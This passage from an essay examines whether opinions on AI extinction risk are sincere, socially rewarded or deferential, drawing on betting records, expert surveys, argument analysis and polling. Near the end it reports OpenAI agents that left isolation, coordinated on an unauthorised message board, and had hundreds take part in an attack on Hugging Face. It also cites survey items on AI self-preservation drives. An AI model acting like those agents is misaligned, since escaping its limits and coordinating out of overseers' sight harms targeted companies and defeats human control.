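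Adding up the signs doesn't help much, because they are far from independent. Fear makes a person talkative, certain and angry all at once. Six independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise the chance that a position is held for social reward from 30% to 71%, but signs that overlap this much would raise it less. The percentages are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. A critic who can't imagine sincerely fearing AI will underestimate how often sincere people get upset, and so will treat being upset as stronger evidence of a social motive than it is.

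Hanson's list, which Farnam Street's *Opinion Warning Signs* reproduces, has 20 signs that opinions "function more to signal loyalty and ability than to estimate truth". They fall roughly into five groups:

- *Rivalry.* You find it hard to get excited about a cause until you know that others oppose it. You hesitate to accept a rival's claim, even on a subject you had no view about, or to take a position that raises a rival's status. You easily conclude that people who disagree are insincere or stupid, and you forgive sloppy arguments from your own side.
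- *Lack of curiosity.* You feel strongly but haven't looked for much evidence, and you struggle to list the weak points in your position. You don't much care what exactly people are arguing about, what it implies in practice or what larger questions lie behind it. A topic doesn't attract you because it is important and neglected, and it bores you if you won't get to talk about it.
- *Discomfort without a side.* You dislike being near the middle, being very unsure who is right, or having no opinion on something that everyone discusses.
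- *Rigidity.* You are slow to change a public position when you learn something new. Talking to clever people who know more doesn't move you much, and you care more about being consistent than about being accurate.
- *Name-dropping and nearness.* You are eager to mention important people when you explain your views, and you care far more about current events nearby than about similar ones that are distant in place or time.

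The signs about curiosity are the most useful for AI, because fear doesn't explain a lack of curiosity. Patients who are afraid of a disease usually want to know what it does. If someone warns daily that AI will kill us but has never wondered how, social reward becomes a more likely explanation, though he may also have taken the conclusion from a trusted source without the reasoning. Rigidity is a poorer sign, since Levy thinks laypeople are often right to ignore arguments that experts have presumably considered. The sign about nearness would count against ethicists and in favour of doomers, but there is also a good reason to care about present harms, which are easier to check and fix.

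### Tests on which the explanations differ

A better test looks at behaviour that would differ depending on whether someone holds a position for social reward, is deferring to sources they trust, or is saying something they don't believe. Social reward and deference are the hardest to tell apart, because most people's friends agree with the sources they trust.

| Question | Social reward | Deference | Insincere report |
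|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person's camp predict their opinions on logically unrelated questions? | Yes, where their friends care about the answer | Yes, wherever their trusted sources have a view, however dull the question | Yes in public, much less in private |
| Do their public and anonymous answers differ? | Little, since they believe what their friends reward | Little | A lot |
| Does their rating of an argument depend on who made it? | Yes, even if they could check it themselves | Yes, if they can't check it | Only when others can see the rating |
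| Do their views follow a change of employer or friends? | Yes, and the old views fade when the reward stops | Only if they come to trust different sources | Their statements change at once and their private views don't |
| Do their views move with new evidence? | When the group's position moves | When their sources' position moves | Their private views may move while their statements stay the same |

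If people who agree about AI risk also agree on unrelated questions, they may be seeking social reward or deferring to the same people. The questions have to be truly unrelated. A libertarian may oppose both AI regulation and rent control on the same principle, so holding both positions is not evidence of either motive. To separate reward from deference, a researcher could compare a question people feel strongly about with a dull one. Suppose a writer whom AI safety researchers admire has views on whether fish feel pain and on which vitamin pills are useless. Readers who trust his judgement should tend to share both views. If they share only his view on fish pain, a subject their friends argue about at dinner, reward is the likelier explanation.

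Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*. We have only his word for the private conversations, and at least one senior researcher has been open about his alarm. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. A survey could ask the same employees once by name and once anonymously. Matching answers would be good evidence that they weren't lying, but wouldn't rule out crony beliefs, because people would report those anonymously too. Paying for accurate answers narrows some partisan gaps, but it wouldn't help with extinction because no one can check the answers.

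Researchers could show people the same paragraph about AI under Yudkowsky's name or LeCun's to test whether their judgment depends on who made the argument. Deference would also make the name matter, so the paragraph should contain everything a reader needs to check it. Joshi's *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* cites an experiment in which participants who were paid for accuracy on a shape-recognition task mistakenly judged those who shared their politics to be better at it. Loyalty can therefore affect whom people trust even outside politics. Another test is to have an ally concede a point to the other side. People who hold their position out of deference would find this unusually convincing, because the ally is speaking against his own leaning, whereas people who hold it for social reward would call him a traitor.

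A change of employer or friends can help show whether someone holds a position for social reward. Joshi cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that Oxford graduates tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is, while Harvard graduates tended to reject it. Coxon describes a similar difference between AI companies, saying that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply absorbed the danger but people at Anthropic understand it well. Colleagues may have persuaded or rewarded each other, or each company may have attracted people who already agreed with it. To find out, a researcher would need to know employees' views before they arrived, and would ideally study people who hadn't chosen the move, such as the staff of a start-up that a larger company bought. The researcher could also follow people after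 they leave. A belief held for reward should weaken once the reward stops, while a belief adopted by deferring to others should last until those sources prove unreliable.

We can use people's reactions to new evidence to test whether they hold a position for social reward, but only if they say beforehand what they expect. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, researchers could have asked members of each camp how likely it was that AI agents would break into an outside company that year. Those who said 5% should have changed their minds more than those who said 60%. Without such a record, everyone can claim to have expected the attack. If a camp's members don't change their views for a week and then all adopt the same interpretation on the same day, they are probably following someone. To learn whether they do so out of trust or for approval, we'd need a case in which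 their friends disagreed with the experts they trust.

### Betting on the end of the world

Simler thinks reluctance to bet is a bad sign because a bet, like any action with consequences, rewards accuracy. Caplan has pressed doomers on this point. Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so in his version of the bet the optimist pays first, and the pessimist repays him with a profit if the world survives.

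Caplan (2017) published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. If AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth.

Caplan stood to gain $100 or lose $100, which looks like even odds and a 50% chance of doom. But Yudkowsky has the use of the money for 13 years. If *r* is the yearly interest rate after inflation and *p* is the chance that the world ends in time, he breaks even when

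100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ = 200 × (1 − *p*)

In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn promised him $500, again adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. The table shows the chance of doom at which each pessimist breaks even, with the length of Colbourn's bet rounded up to four years.

| Interest rate after inflation | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn, 4 years |
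|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

It would be a mistake to read Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan as a forecast. At 5.5%, it is an ordinary loan, which he could reasonably accept even if he were sure that the world would survive. Caplan called it primarily a bet that interest rates would stay below that level, and Yudkowsky wrote under the announcement that it did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them that a computer would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his. So he half-jokingly asked Caplan to bet on the survival of the world.

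Colbourn accepted much harsher terms, in effect borrowing at about 19% a year after inflation. That is better evidence that he expects disaster, although a campaigner might also think it worth $250 to show publicly how serious he is.

We learn much less from a refusal. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone before 2030, which most people would consider alarming. At 2% interest, an ordinary four-year loan of $250 costs $271 to repay. Since there is a one-in-ten chance that she will never have to repay, Maya should be willing to promise up to $301. Caplan wants $500, so she should refuse. Even on terms that suited her, she would gain only about $30 from the bet.

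*You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on LessWrong, gives more reasons why someone who expects a catastrophe might refuse to bet on it. Someone who bets on a catastrophe by 2030 loses if it comes in 2032. Money may be worthless by the end, and different disasters call for different preparations. The author thinks the main reason is social. A campaigner who spent her pension on a farewell tour and a bunker would put off the officials she hoped to persuade. People with sincere fears therefore have a social reason to behave normally, and their ordinary savings accounts are poor evidence that they are pretending.

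Caplan adds that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years. His point has some force against people who are nearly certain. The LessWrong essay retells the psychologist Paul Bloom's story of a computer science professor who gave humanity a 99% chance of extinction within about ten years, then dodged questions about whether he was saving for retirement. But the essay also notes that people with a fatal diagnosis change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs and moderate changes in things like donations. If people who know they are dying don't spend much more, we can't infer much from a professor who doesn't either. Borrowing also doesn't make sense for Maya, who thinks she has a 90% chance of being alive to repay the debt. If she had more money, she might prefer to spend it on preventing the disaster.

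Some doomers say they have bet on their beliefs by buying Nvidia shares, and got rich. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* lists this as one of two common answers; the other is that markets can't price an AI catastrophe. But buying Nvidia is a bet that AI will be powerful, which an accelerationist would also make.

Bets on nearer events avoid most of these problems. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that AI would bring explosive economic growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a probability of 60 ÷ 300, or 20%. Nobody pays until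 the result is known, so interest rates don't distort the odds. The winners will be alive to collect, and official statistics will settle almost any dispute. If anything, MacAskill's side should put the chance above 20%, because they would win in a much richer country, where they would need the money less.

Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a broader bet with Caplan, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, what it was in 2024. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. These odds imply a one-in-six chance that Karnofsky wins. Quadrupling output in 20 years would take average growth of about 7.2% a year, and Karnofsky reckons his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period.

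These bets show that both sides mean what they say about how much AI will change the economy. They are weaker evidence of fear, since someone who expects AI to make everyone rich would also side with MacAskill and Karnofsky. Testing fear would take a bet on a harm short of extinction, such as AI systems causing a certain number of deaths by a certain date without being told to. For someone who had publicly predicted such harms, refusing that bet would be more suspicious than refusing Caplan's. Someone who expects no warning before the catastrophe could still decline in good faith, but others would then have no early way to check the claim.

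### Giving something up

People can also back a belief by making a sacrifice. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave. He had worked there for four months, and shares vest only after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that most earlier researchers who left AI companies over safety had stayed for years and cashed out their stock first. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he also accuses of acting irresponsibly.

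The sacrifice makes it unlikely that he was only pretending to be alarmed. It also answers the suspicion that he was advertising Anthropic's product, since he holds none of its stock. But it doesn't show whether he acted from conviction or loyalty, because his post drew more than 125 million views, by Mint's count, and people who fear AI had every reason to admire him for the money he had lost. In the commune, too, newcomers earn trust by accepting a loss that half-hearted ones would avoid. He may also have deferred to his colleagues at Anthropic, who he said talked of "crunch time", although he had spent three years training AI models and could judge their progress for himself.

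The order of events might help show whether someone holds a position for social reward. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon said that he at first decided only to leave. If so, he accepted the loss of his job before he planned to speak publicly, which suggests conviction, but we have only his word for it.

A sacrifice would be stronger evidence of conviction if it lowered the person's standing in his own camp. For example, a safety researcher in Berkeley might tell his housemates that the risk is tiny, or an accelerationist investor might call for a pause. Someone motivated by loyalty would be expected to keep quiet in either case. A sacrifice that nobody hears about would also suggest conviction, but researchers can't easily study those.

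We should be equally careful about people who make no sacrifice. Coxon says that his former colleagues understand the danger and stay because they believe nobody else would act responsibly. But someone who likes the salary also has a reason to stay, so we can't infer their motive from that choice alone.

### What a mistake costs the holder

Hanson remarks in *Belief Signaling* that people want accurate beliefs mainly when the stakes are high. The relevant stakes are how much a person's own mistake would harm them, so the remark is easy to misapply to AI, where extinction would be as bad as anything could be. Joshi points out that a bad climate policy might hurt a climate change sceptic badly, while her own mistake does her almost no harm. Similarly, a bystander who dies in an AI catastrophe would have died whatever he believed about it.

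| Who holds the opinion | What their own mistake costs them | What other people can reward them with |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Almost nothing | Approval, if their friends care about AI |
| Investor | A great deal on which companies will profit, but nothing on extinction, which would wipe out every portfolio | Clients and a reputation for foresight |
| Laboratory employee | A failed project or a security breach if they misjudge today's systems, but little on extinction unless their own work tips the balance | Colleagues' respect, promotion and, if they stay, shares |
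| Campaigner | Embarrassment if a dated prediction fails, and little if they give no date | Income, status and perhaps most of their friends |

The same person can judge one claim about AI reliably and another unreliably. An investor has good reason to be right about next year's demand for chips, but this doesn't make his opinion on extinction risk any better than a bystander's. Employees of AI labs have the best incentives to understand current models. Campaigners on either side probably have the most to lose by changing their minds. That doesn't show that a particular campaigner has been swayed, because she may have formed her opinion before taking the job.

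### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

If every test showed that a man believes AI will kill everyone because his friends reward him for it, we would know why he believes it, but we would have learned nothing about what AI will do. The same would be true of a man whose friends reward him for laughing at the idea.

The discovery could still give him a reason to be less confident. Joshi makes this argument about what he calls creedal beliefs, the moral, political, religious and ideological assumptions that bind communities together. He starts from John Stuart Mill's remark that the causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Joshi doesn't think chance alone is the problem. Someone waiting in a café for a late friend might pick up a book and learn about a medieval city's economy. She wouldn't have learned this if the friend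 had been on time, but her belief is reliable if the book is. She would have reason to doubt it if whatever produced it would have done so whether or not it was true.

People usually can't tell by introspection whether they hold a belief for social reward. Joshi compares them to pilots short of oxygen, whose judgement seems fine to them while it is failing. Pilots can still know that their judgement tends to fail above a certain altitude, and rely on set procedures there. Joshi's three conditions can serve as a similar warning: the believer has little at stake, the audience is interested, and the evidence is hard to check. People should lower their confidence in a belief that meets all three.

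Joshi doesn't say how much to adjust a belief for social pressure. One way to decide is to ask how much evidence the group's agreement provides. Suppose Nadia put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% before she moved to Berkeley and 40% a year later. If her new friends would have said the same things whether or not they were true, their agreement isn't evidence, and she should undo whatever part of the rise came from it. She can keep the part that came from arguments she has checked, so she may end up at 25%. Omar, who also started at 10%, joined a venture capital firm and now says 1%. By the same reasoning, he should raise his estimate to undo whatever part of the drop came from his colleagues' agreement.

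The social reward for a belief varies with where people live and whom they depend on. Joshi notes that a young professional in New York loses little by being an atheist, so the argument has less force against religious beliefs there than in a community that shuns unbelievers. Likewise, fear of AI may be a creedal belief in a shared house in Berkeley and an ordinary opinion in a town where nobody discusses it. The argument doesn't apply to someone who defies his community for the sake of it, but he is no more likely to be right.

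The three conditions seem to cover too much, because they also fit the belief that humans built the pyramids. A person who said that aliens built them would be ridiculed, would lose nothing by being wrong, and could not easily check. Joshi replies that we needn't doubt the ordinary view, because the question isn't a mark of tribal identity and scholars of the pyramids work free of such pressures, so we can rely on them. This reply is weaker for AI, because many of the people who know most about it work for the companies or for organisations funded by one side of the debate. The best substitute may be experts whose friends and employers would have preferred a different answer.

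Social pressure can also improve beliefs. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan describes a lunch group at George Mason University whose members must bet on a claim or change their minds, and think less of anyone who does neither. A belief that survived such a group would deserve more confidence because of that pressure. But the rule works only for claims that a bet can settle, which excludes predictions of human extinction.

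Joshi's conditions fit safety researchers' fear of extinction, accelerationists' dismissal of it, and many ethicists' conviction that it distracts from real harms. They also fit the accusation that other people hold their views for social reward. An accelerationist who calls the doomers a cult loses nothing if he has misread their motives, his friends enjoy hearing it, and nobody can easily prove him wrong. By Joshi's argument, the accelerationist should be less sure of the charge. Hanson's list also includes finding it easy to think one's opponents insincere.

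## What studies of opinion about AI risk show

People in the AI debate have seldom had data to support their claims about one another's motives. Researchers have since surveyed AI experts, analyzed their public arguments and mapped who writes papers with whom, and pollsters tracked American opinion through the summer of 2026. This work shows quite clearly what people disagree about, but it reveals much less about why each side believes what it does.

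### Two bundles of opinion among experts

People's opinions should cluster if they hold them to show which group they belong to, or if they take them from the same few sources. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such clusters among people who work on AI. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's at 99% and LeCun's at effectively zero.

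Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. Two-thirds were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Ten were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews about existential risk. The table gives the share of all participants who agreed with six of the statements, followed by each group's average rating.

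| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
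| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who called catastrophic risks overstated also tended to say that AIs will be tools and that we can always turn them off, an outlook Field calls "AI as a controllable tool". People who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, an outlook Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Those with the "controllable tool" outlook also wanted AGI sooner.

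The opinions in these bundles are only loosely correlated. For example, thinking that AGI is too far off to worry about has a correlation of 0.33 with thinking that the risks are overstated, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. One answer therefore accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the other. And since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks while 43% thought people overstate them, at least a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, but it is a poor way to signal membership in either camp.

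The statements are also logically related. Someone who thinks that AIs will have no goals of their own has good reason to think that we can turn them off, whatever her friends believe. The statement least related to the others is that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare we should care about. Field describes support for it as cutting across the usual divides, which would be evidence that it isn't a badge of group membership. But its correlation with expecting self-preservation drives was also 0.33, and safety researchers rated it 4.29, compared with about 3.3 for academics and 3.2 for people in industry. Even this pattern could arise without social reward, since a being that wants to survive is a more likely candidate for having a welfare.

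A survey can also find only the camps its questions allow for. All nine statements came from a debate about existential risk, so participants could express little beyond whether they worried about it. Some objected when Field let them write freely. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that the pressing problem was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another named slow harms to society, such as inequality and fake news. These are the ethicists' concerns, and neither bundle includes them.

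### Does knowing more make experts worry more?

Field also asked participants how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea, used in Häggström's argument, that an AI with almost any goal would be better able to achieve it by staying switched on and gaining resources. Another was "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors.

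Participants who knew the safety terms worried more. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Participants who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

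The knowledge gap is smaller than Field's abstract suggests. Field writes there that only 21% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Elsewhere Field reports that 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it, and some of the 63% had heard of it too.

A few people may also account for most of the link between knowledge and worry. The safety researchers' average ratings are all exact sevenths (1.86 is 13 ÷ 7, for example), so it seems that only seven of the ten rated the statements. Suppose that about 80 people answered both questions, that these seven knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and that knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's opinion. On Field's averages, the gap between the seven and the rest would by itself produce a correlation of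 about −0.2, close to the one Field found. The correlation would then reflect only that safety researchers know their field's terms and worry about AI risk.

Even if the link holds among the others, reading about instrumental convergence may lead people to worry, or worry may lead them to read about it. Newcomers to the safety community also pick up the terms, along with friendships and jobs there. Levy would expect the same pattern from people who sincerely trust the researchers who coined the terms.

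Field's reading experiment could have helped, because it gave people arguments without changing their social circles. Halfway through the survey, each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The others were a general warning about new technologies by Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article about stopping malicious uses of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants then rated the statements again.

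Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and the three warnings had no clearly different effect from the *WIRED* article. Field infers that people hold stable worldviews and may get defensive about them. The experiment was too small to show that, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, and a modest effect would not have shown up. People with sincere opinions also have little reason to change them after five minutes' reading. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing, but it differed from the others in author, argument and style, so we can't tell whether his name or his reasoning persuaded them.

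The low response rate limits all these results, since people who care about AI safety were probably more likely to answer, as Field acknowledges. But the survey does count against the idea that fear of AI is just a local custom in Berkeley. Field also cites a much larger survey by AI Impacts of thousands of NeurIPS authors, most of whom presumably had no connection with LessWrong. Roughly 40% of respondents gave AI more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome.

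### What the arguments turn on

People may hold a position for the sake of their friends and give other reasons for it, but those reasons show what the two sides at least claim to disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) collected such reasons from transcripts of 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman interviews scientists, company heads and writers.

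The method has three steps. First, language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises that support them, and sort the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, value judgements and definitions. Next, the models compare every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker to find premises that can't both be true. Finally, they identify the "roots", which are the clashes that would remain if the two speakers settled all the others.

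LeCun argues that future AIs that try to manipulate people will first have to get past those people's own AI assistants, which will act like spam filters, and that every past breakthrough has brought countermeasures. Yampolskiy argues that guaranteeing control over a superintelligent machine would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, and that extinction allows no second attempt. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but their underlying disagreements are about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives.

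Other pairs follow much the same pattern. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise in arguments about existential risk | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest are definitions. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and much less about what it does now or what would be good or bad. This supports Brennan's reply to the TESCREAL theory, that the dispute is over how likely AI is to kill us, not over philosophy.

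The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. Koçak and her colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them. A more serious problem is that about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated. The models supplied these premises on the assumption that the speaker was coherent. Someone who holds a position out of loyalty may not be coherent, and the method would make their reasoning look more coherent than it is.

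Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests hold their views, and they warn that the reasoning people express need not match their private reasoning. The guests' theories about causes don't establish that their disagreement is sincere, even though people who are only displaying allegiance don't need such theories. Kahan's gun control problem was also about causes, and politics still seems to have affected how people read it. Williams also expects socially rewarded beliefs to come with plausible arguments, and a guest who feared losing his friends would be unlikely to give that as a reason for his view.

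The pessimists seem to have thought about their position. Their conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for the optimists and 5.33 for neutral speakers, and the difference between pessimists and neutral speakers remained after controlling for topic, profession, gender and date. People who merely repeated a slogan would give fewer premises. But Fridman invites guests who can talk for hours, and Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they needed to explain more.

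On existential risk, 82% of the opposing pairs reached incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on AI companions. Many people who sound like opponents about companions are making compatible claims, such as that chatbots relieve loneliness and that human friends are better. When they do disagree, it is often over what counts as a real relationship, although the numbers are too small to be sure that values matter more in that dispute. People in opposite camps on existential risk usually do contradict each other, which gives them a reason to argue heatedly that has nothing to do with status.

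In a 2024 project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who were concerned about AI and forecasters who were sceptical. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to find out exactly where they disagree and what would change their minds. Koçak and colleagues report that months of structured discussion among small groups of experts brought their views little closer, and that the collaboration, like their own analysis, traced the dispute to disagreements about causes and forecasts more than about morals.

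The forecasters may have failed to converge because the events in dispute lie years ahead, so they could argue for months without getting new observations. They may also have started from different estimates or trusted different experts. Simler might instead take the lack of convergence as a sign that something other than evidence was holding their opinions in place. But the discussions at least gave each side a chance to find out whether the other was only posing, and the lasting disagreement over substance suggests that neither was.

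### Separate circles of researchers

Ethicists and safety researchers often describe each other as strangers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then labelled each author by the keywords in their papers.

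In the paper's co-authorship network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If the 1,233 regular authors who wrote only on safety and the 1,003 who wrote only on ethics had chosen co-authors at random from their combined group, only about half of the pairings would have stayed within a field. The separation is real, but the paper overstates how complete it is. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328, or 51%, fell into neither group because their papers contained keywords from both fields, though this doesn't necessarily mean they had joined both communities.

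Some of the other gaps are modest. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethicist through a chain of up to five collaborations. When they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the figure was 21.5%.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few well-connected people. The top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two sides. But with shuffled labels they still lie on 86.4%, so most of this concentration would appear in any network where some people write far more papers than others. When the researchers removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 5% fell to 50.8% in the real network and 47.5% in the shuffled one. They write that the real connections collapse much faster than chance would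 predict, but by their own figures the real connections hold up slightly better than the shuffled ones.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between AI ethics and AI safety are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields study similar problems. For example, ethicists who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability both try to explain what a model is doing. But people who study similar problems by different methods often publish separately. Someone who audits hiring software needs to know about discrimination law, while someone who tries to stop a model from deceiving its supervisors needs to know how it represents its goals. Roytburg and Miller compared their co-authorship network with shuffled versions of itself, but to tell tribalism from ordinary specialisation, we would also need to know how often researchers in other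 pairs of fields, such as speech and vision, write papers together.

Co-authorship doesn't show what people read or whom they believe. A safety researcher may regularly cite ethicists without ever writing a paper with one. If the separation between the two groups affects opinion, it could do so through trust or social reward, because researchers get both trusted information and approval from their colleagues.

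### Is the subject becoming partisan?

For ordinary Americans, their party is the most powerful source of both trust and social reward in politics. If opinion about AI starts to follow party lines, people will have a new reason to adopt a position without examining it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that commentators are dividing by party faster than voters are.

In *The Left Is Right About AI*, published in The American Conservative, a senior editor describes "a developing right-wing consensus" that doomerism is foolish or worse. He is embarrassed to agree with Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist he usually attacks. He says his readers might reject the view because Klein supports it, since he thinks Klein's past causes became stifling orthodoxies within a few years and this one may too. He agrees with Klein anyway, because he thinks AI agents have shown that they don't behave reliably. Hanson lists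 reluctance to accept a rival's claim as a warning sign, and the editor seems to have noticed that reluctance in himself and overruled it.

His magazine is also less united than that consensus. He says its staff reliably agree about immigration and economic nationalism but are split over AI, with another senior editor on his side and the executive director on the other. Such a split suggests that AI is not yet a loyalty test there. Positions aren't settled on the left either. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accuses the left of largely refusing to engage with the subject. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who complained that all the interesting energy in discussions of humanity's long-range future was on the right.

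The Trump administration's position has also changed. According to Persuasion's June 2026 essay *We Need An AI Regulator*, the White House had taken its advice from opponents of regulation such as Andreessen but then began to favour approving new models before their release. The essay attributes the change to national security officials, who feared that the newest models could break into government computers. Republicans who followed their leaders would therefore have heard different things from the White House and from conservative commentators within the same few months.

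Voters had apparently not divided by party over AI. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, cites the pollster David Shor's report that large majorities of both parties wanted immediate government action on AI, even after his questions had reminded them of competition from China. But one poll doesn't show that this agreement will last, and COVID-19 became a partisan subject within months. Koçak and colleagues also worry that disputes over causes and forecasts, which research could narrow, may harden into disputes over identity that research couldn't narrow.

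If that happens, party divisions alone won't show that people hold their views for social reward, since Levy's account of deference predicts them too.

### The summer of 2026

New evidence arrived in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Shin's *AI doomsday fears are real, but panic isn't the answer*, some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. People who had expected AIs to stay within their limits had more reason to revise their opinions than people who had not.

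American opinion did shift, but the timing makes it hard to credit the evidence. Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in a single week as in the previous year. That week apparently came in September, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and his post went viral. By then the attack had been public for well over a month. Coxon's resignation and post seem to have changed more minds than the attack, which had helped to frighten insiders like him.

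Deference explains this well, because few voters can judge what it means that 700 agents broke into a software platform, but most can understand that a man who knows the technology gave up a fortune. Social reward also explains it, because people had little to gain from an opinion about AI until the people they knew began discussing it. The evidence, the trusted witness and the wider discussion all appeared within about two months, so the polls can't separate their effects.

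The figures themselves need careful reading:

- *Survival.* Shor reported that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could agree with that, because a 2% chance is a threat.
- *Speed.* Nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development in another national poll. It takes no effort to say so, and nobody had to choose what to give up.
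- *Importance.* Even after the jump, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime.

thezvi, who is alarmed about AI himself, doubts that the full extent of the shift would survive if people had to weigh it against other concerns. Widespread agreement on a question that few people rank highly is typical of opinions their holders don't act on. It doesn't show that the opinions are insincere.

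He calls the change a preference cascade, a sudden shift in which people who had kept an opinion to themselves say it aloud once others do. From the New World's *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns* used the same phrase in 2024 to predict the opposite, that the public was about to turn against AI safety after reports that larger models were bringing smaller improvements. Its writer observed that in earlier cascades the staunchest believers had ended up pretending they had always thought the opposite. Both writers saw a hidden majority on their own side. But a rise in public agreement doesn't show that people already held the opinion privately, as a cascade requires, because they may have formed it only recently.

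### Who changed their minds, and who did not

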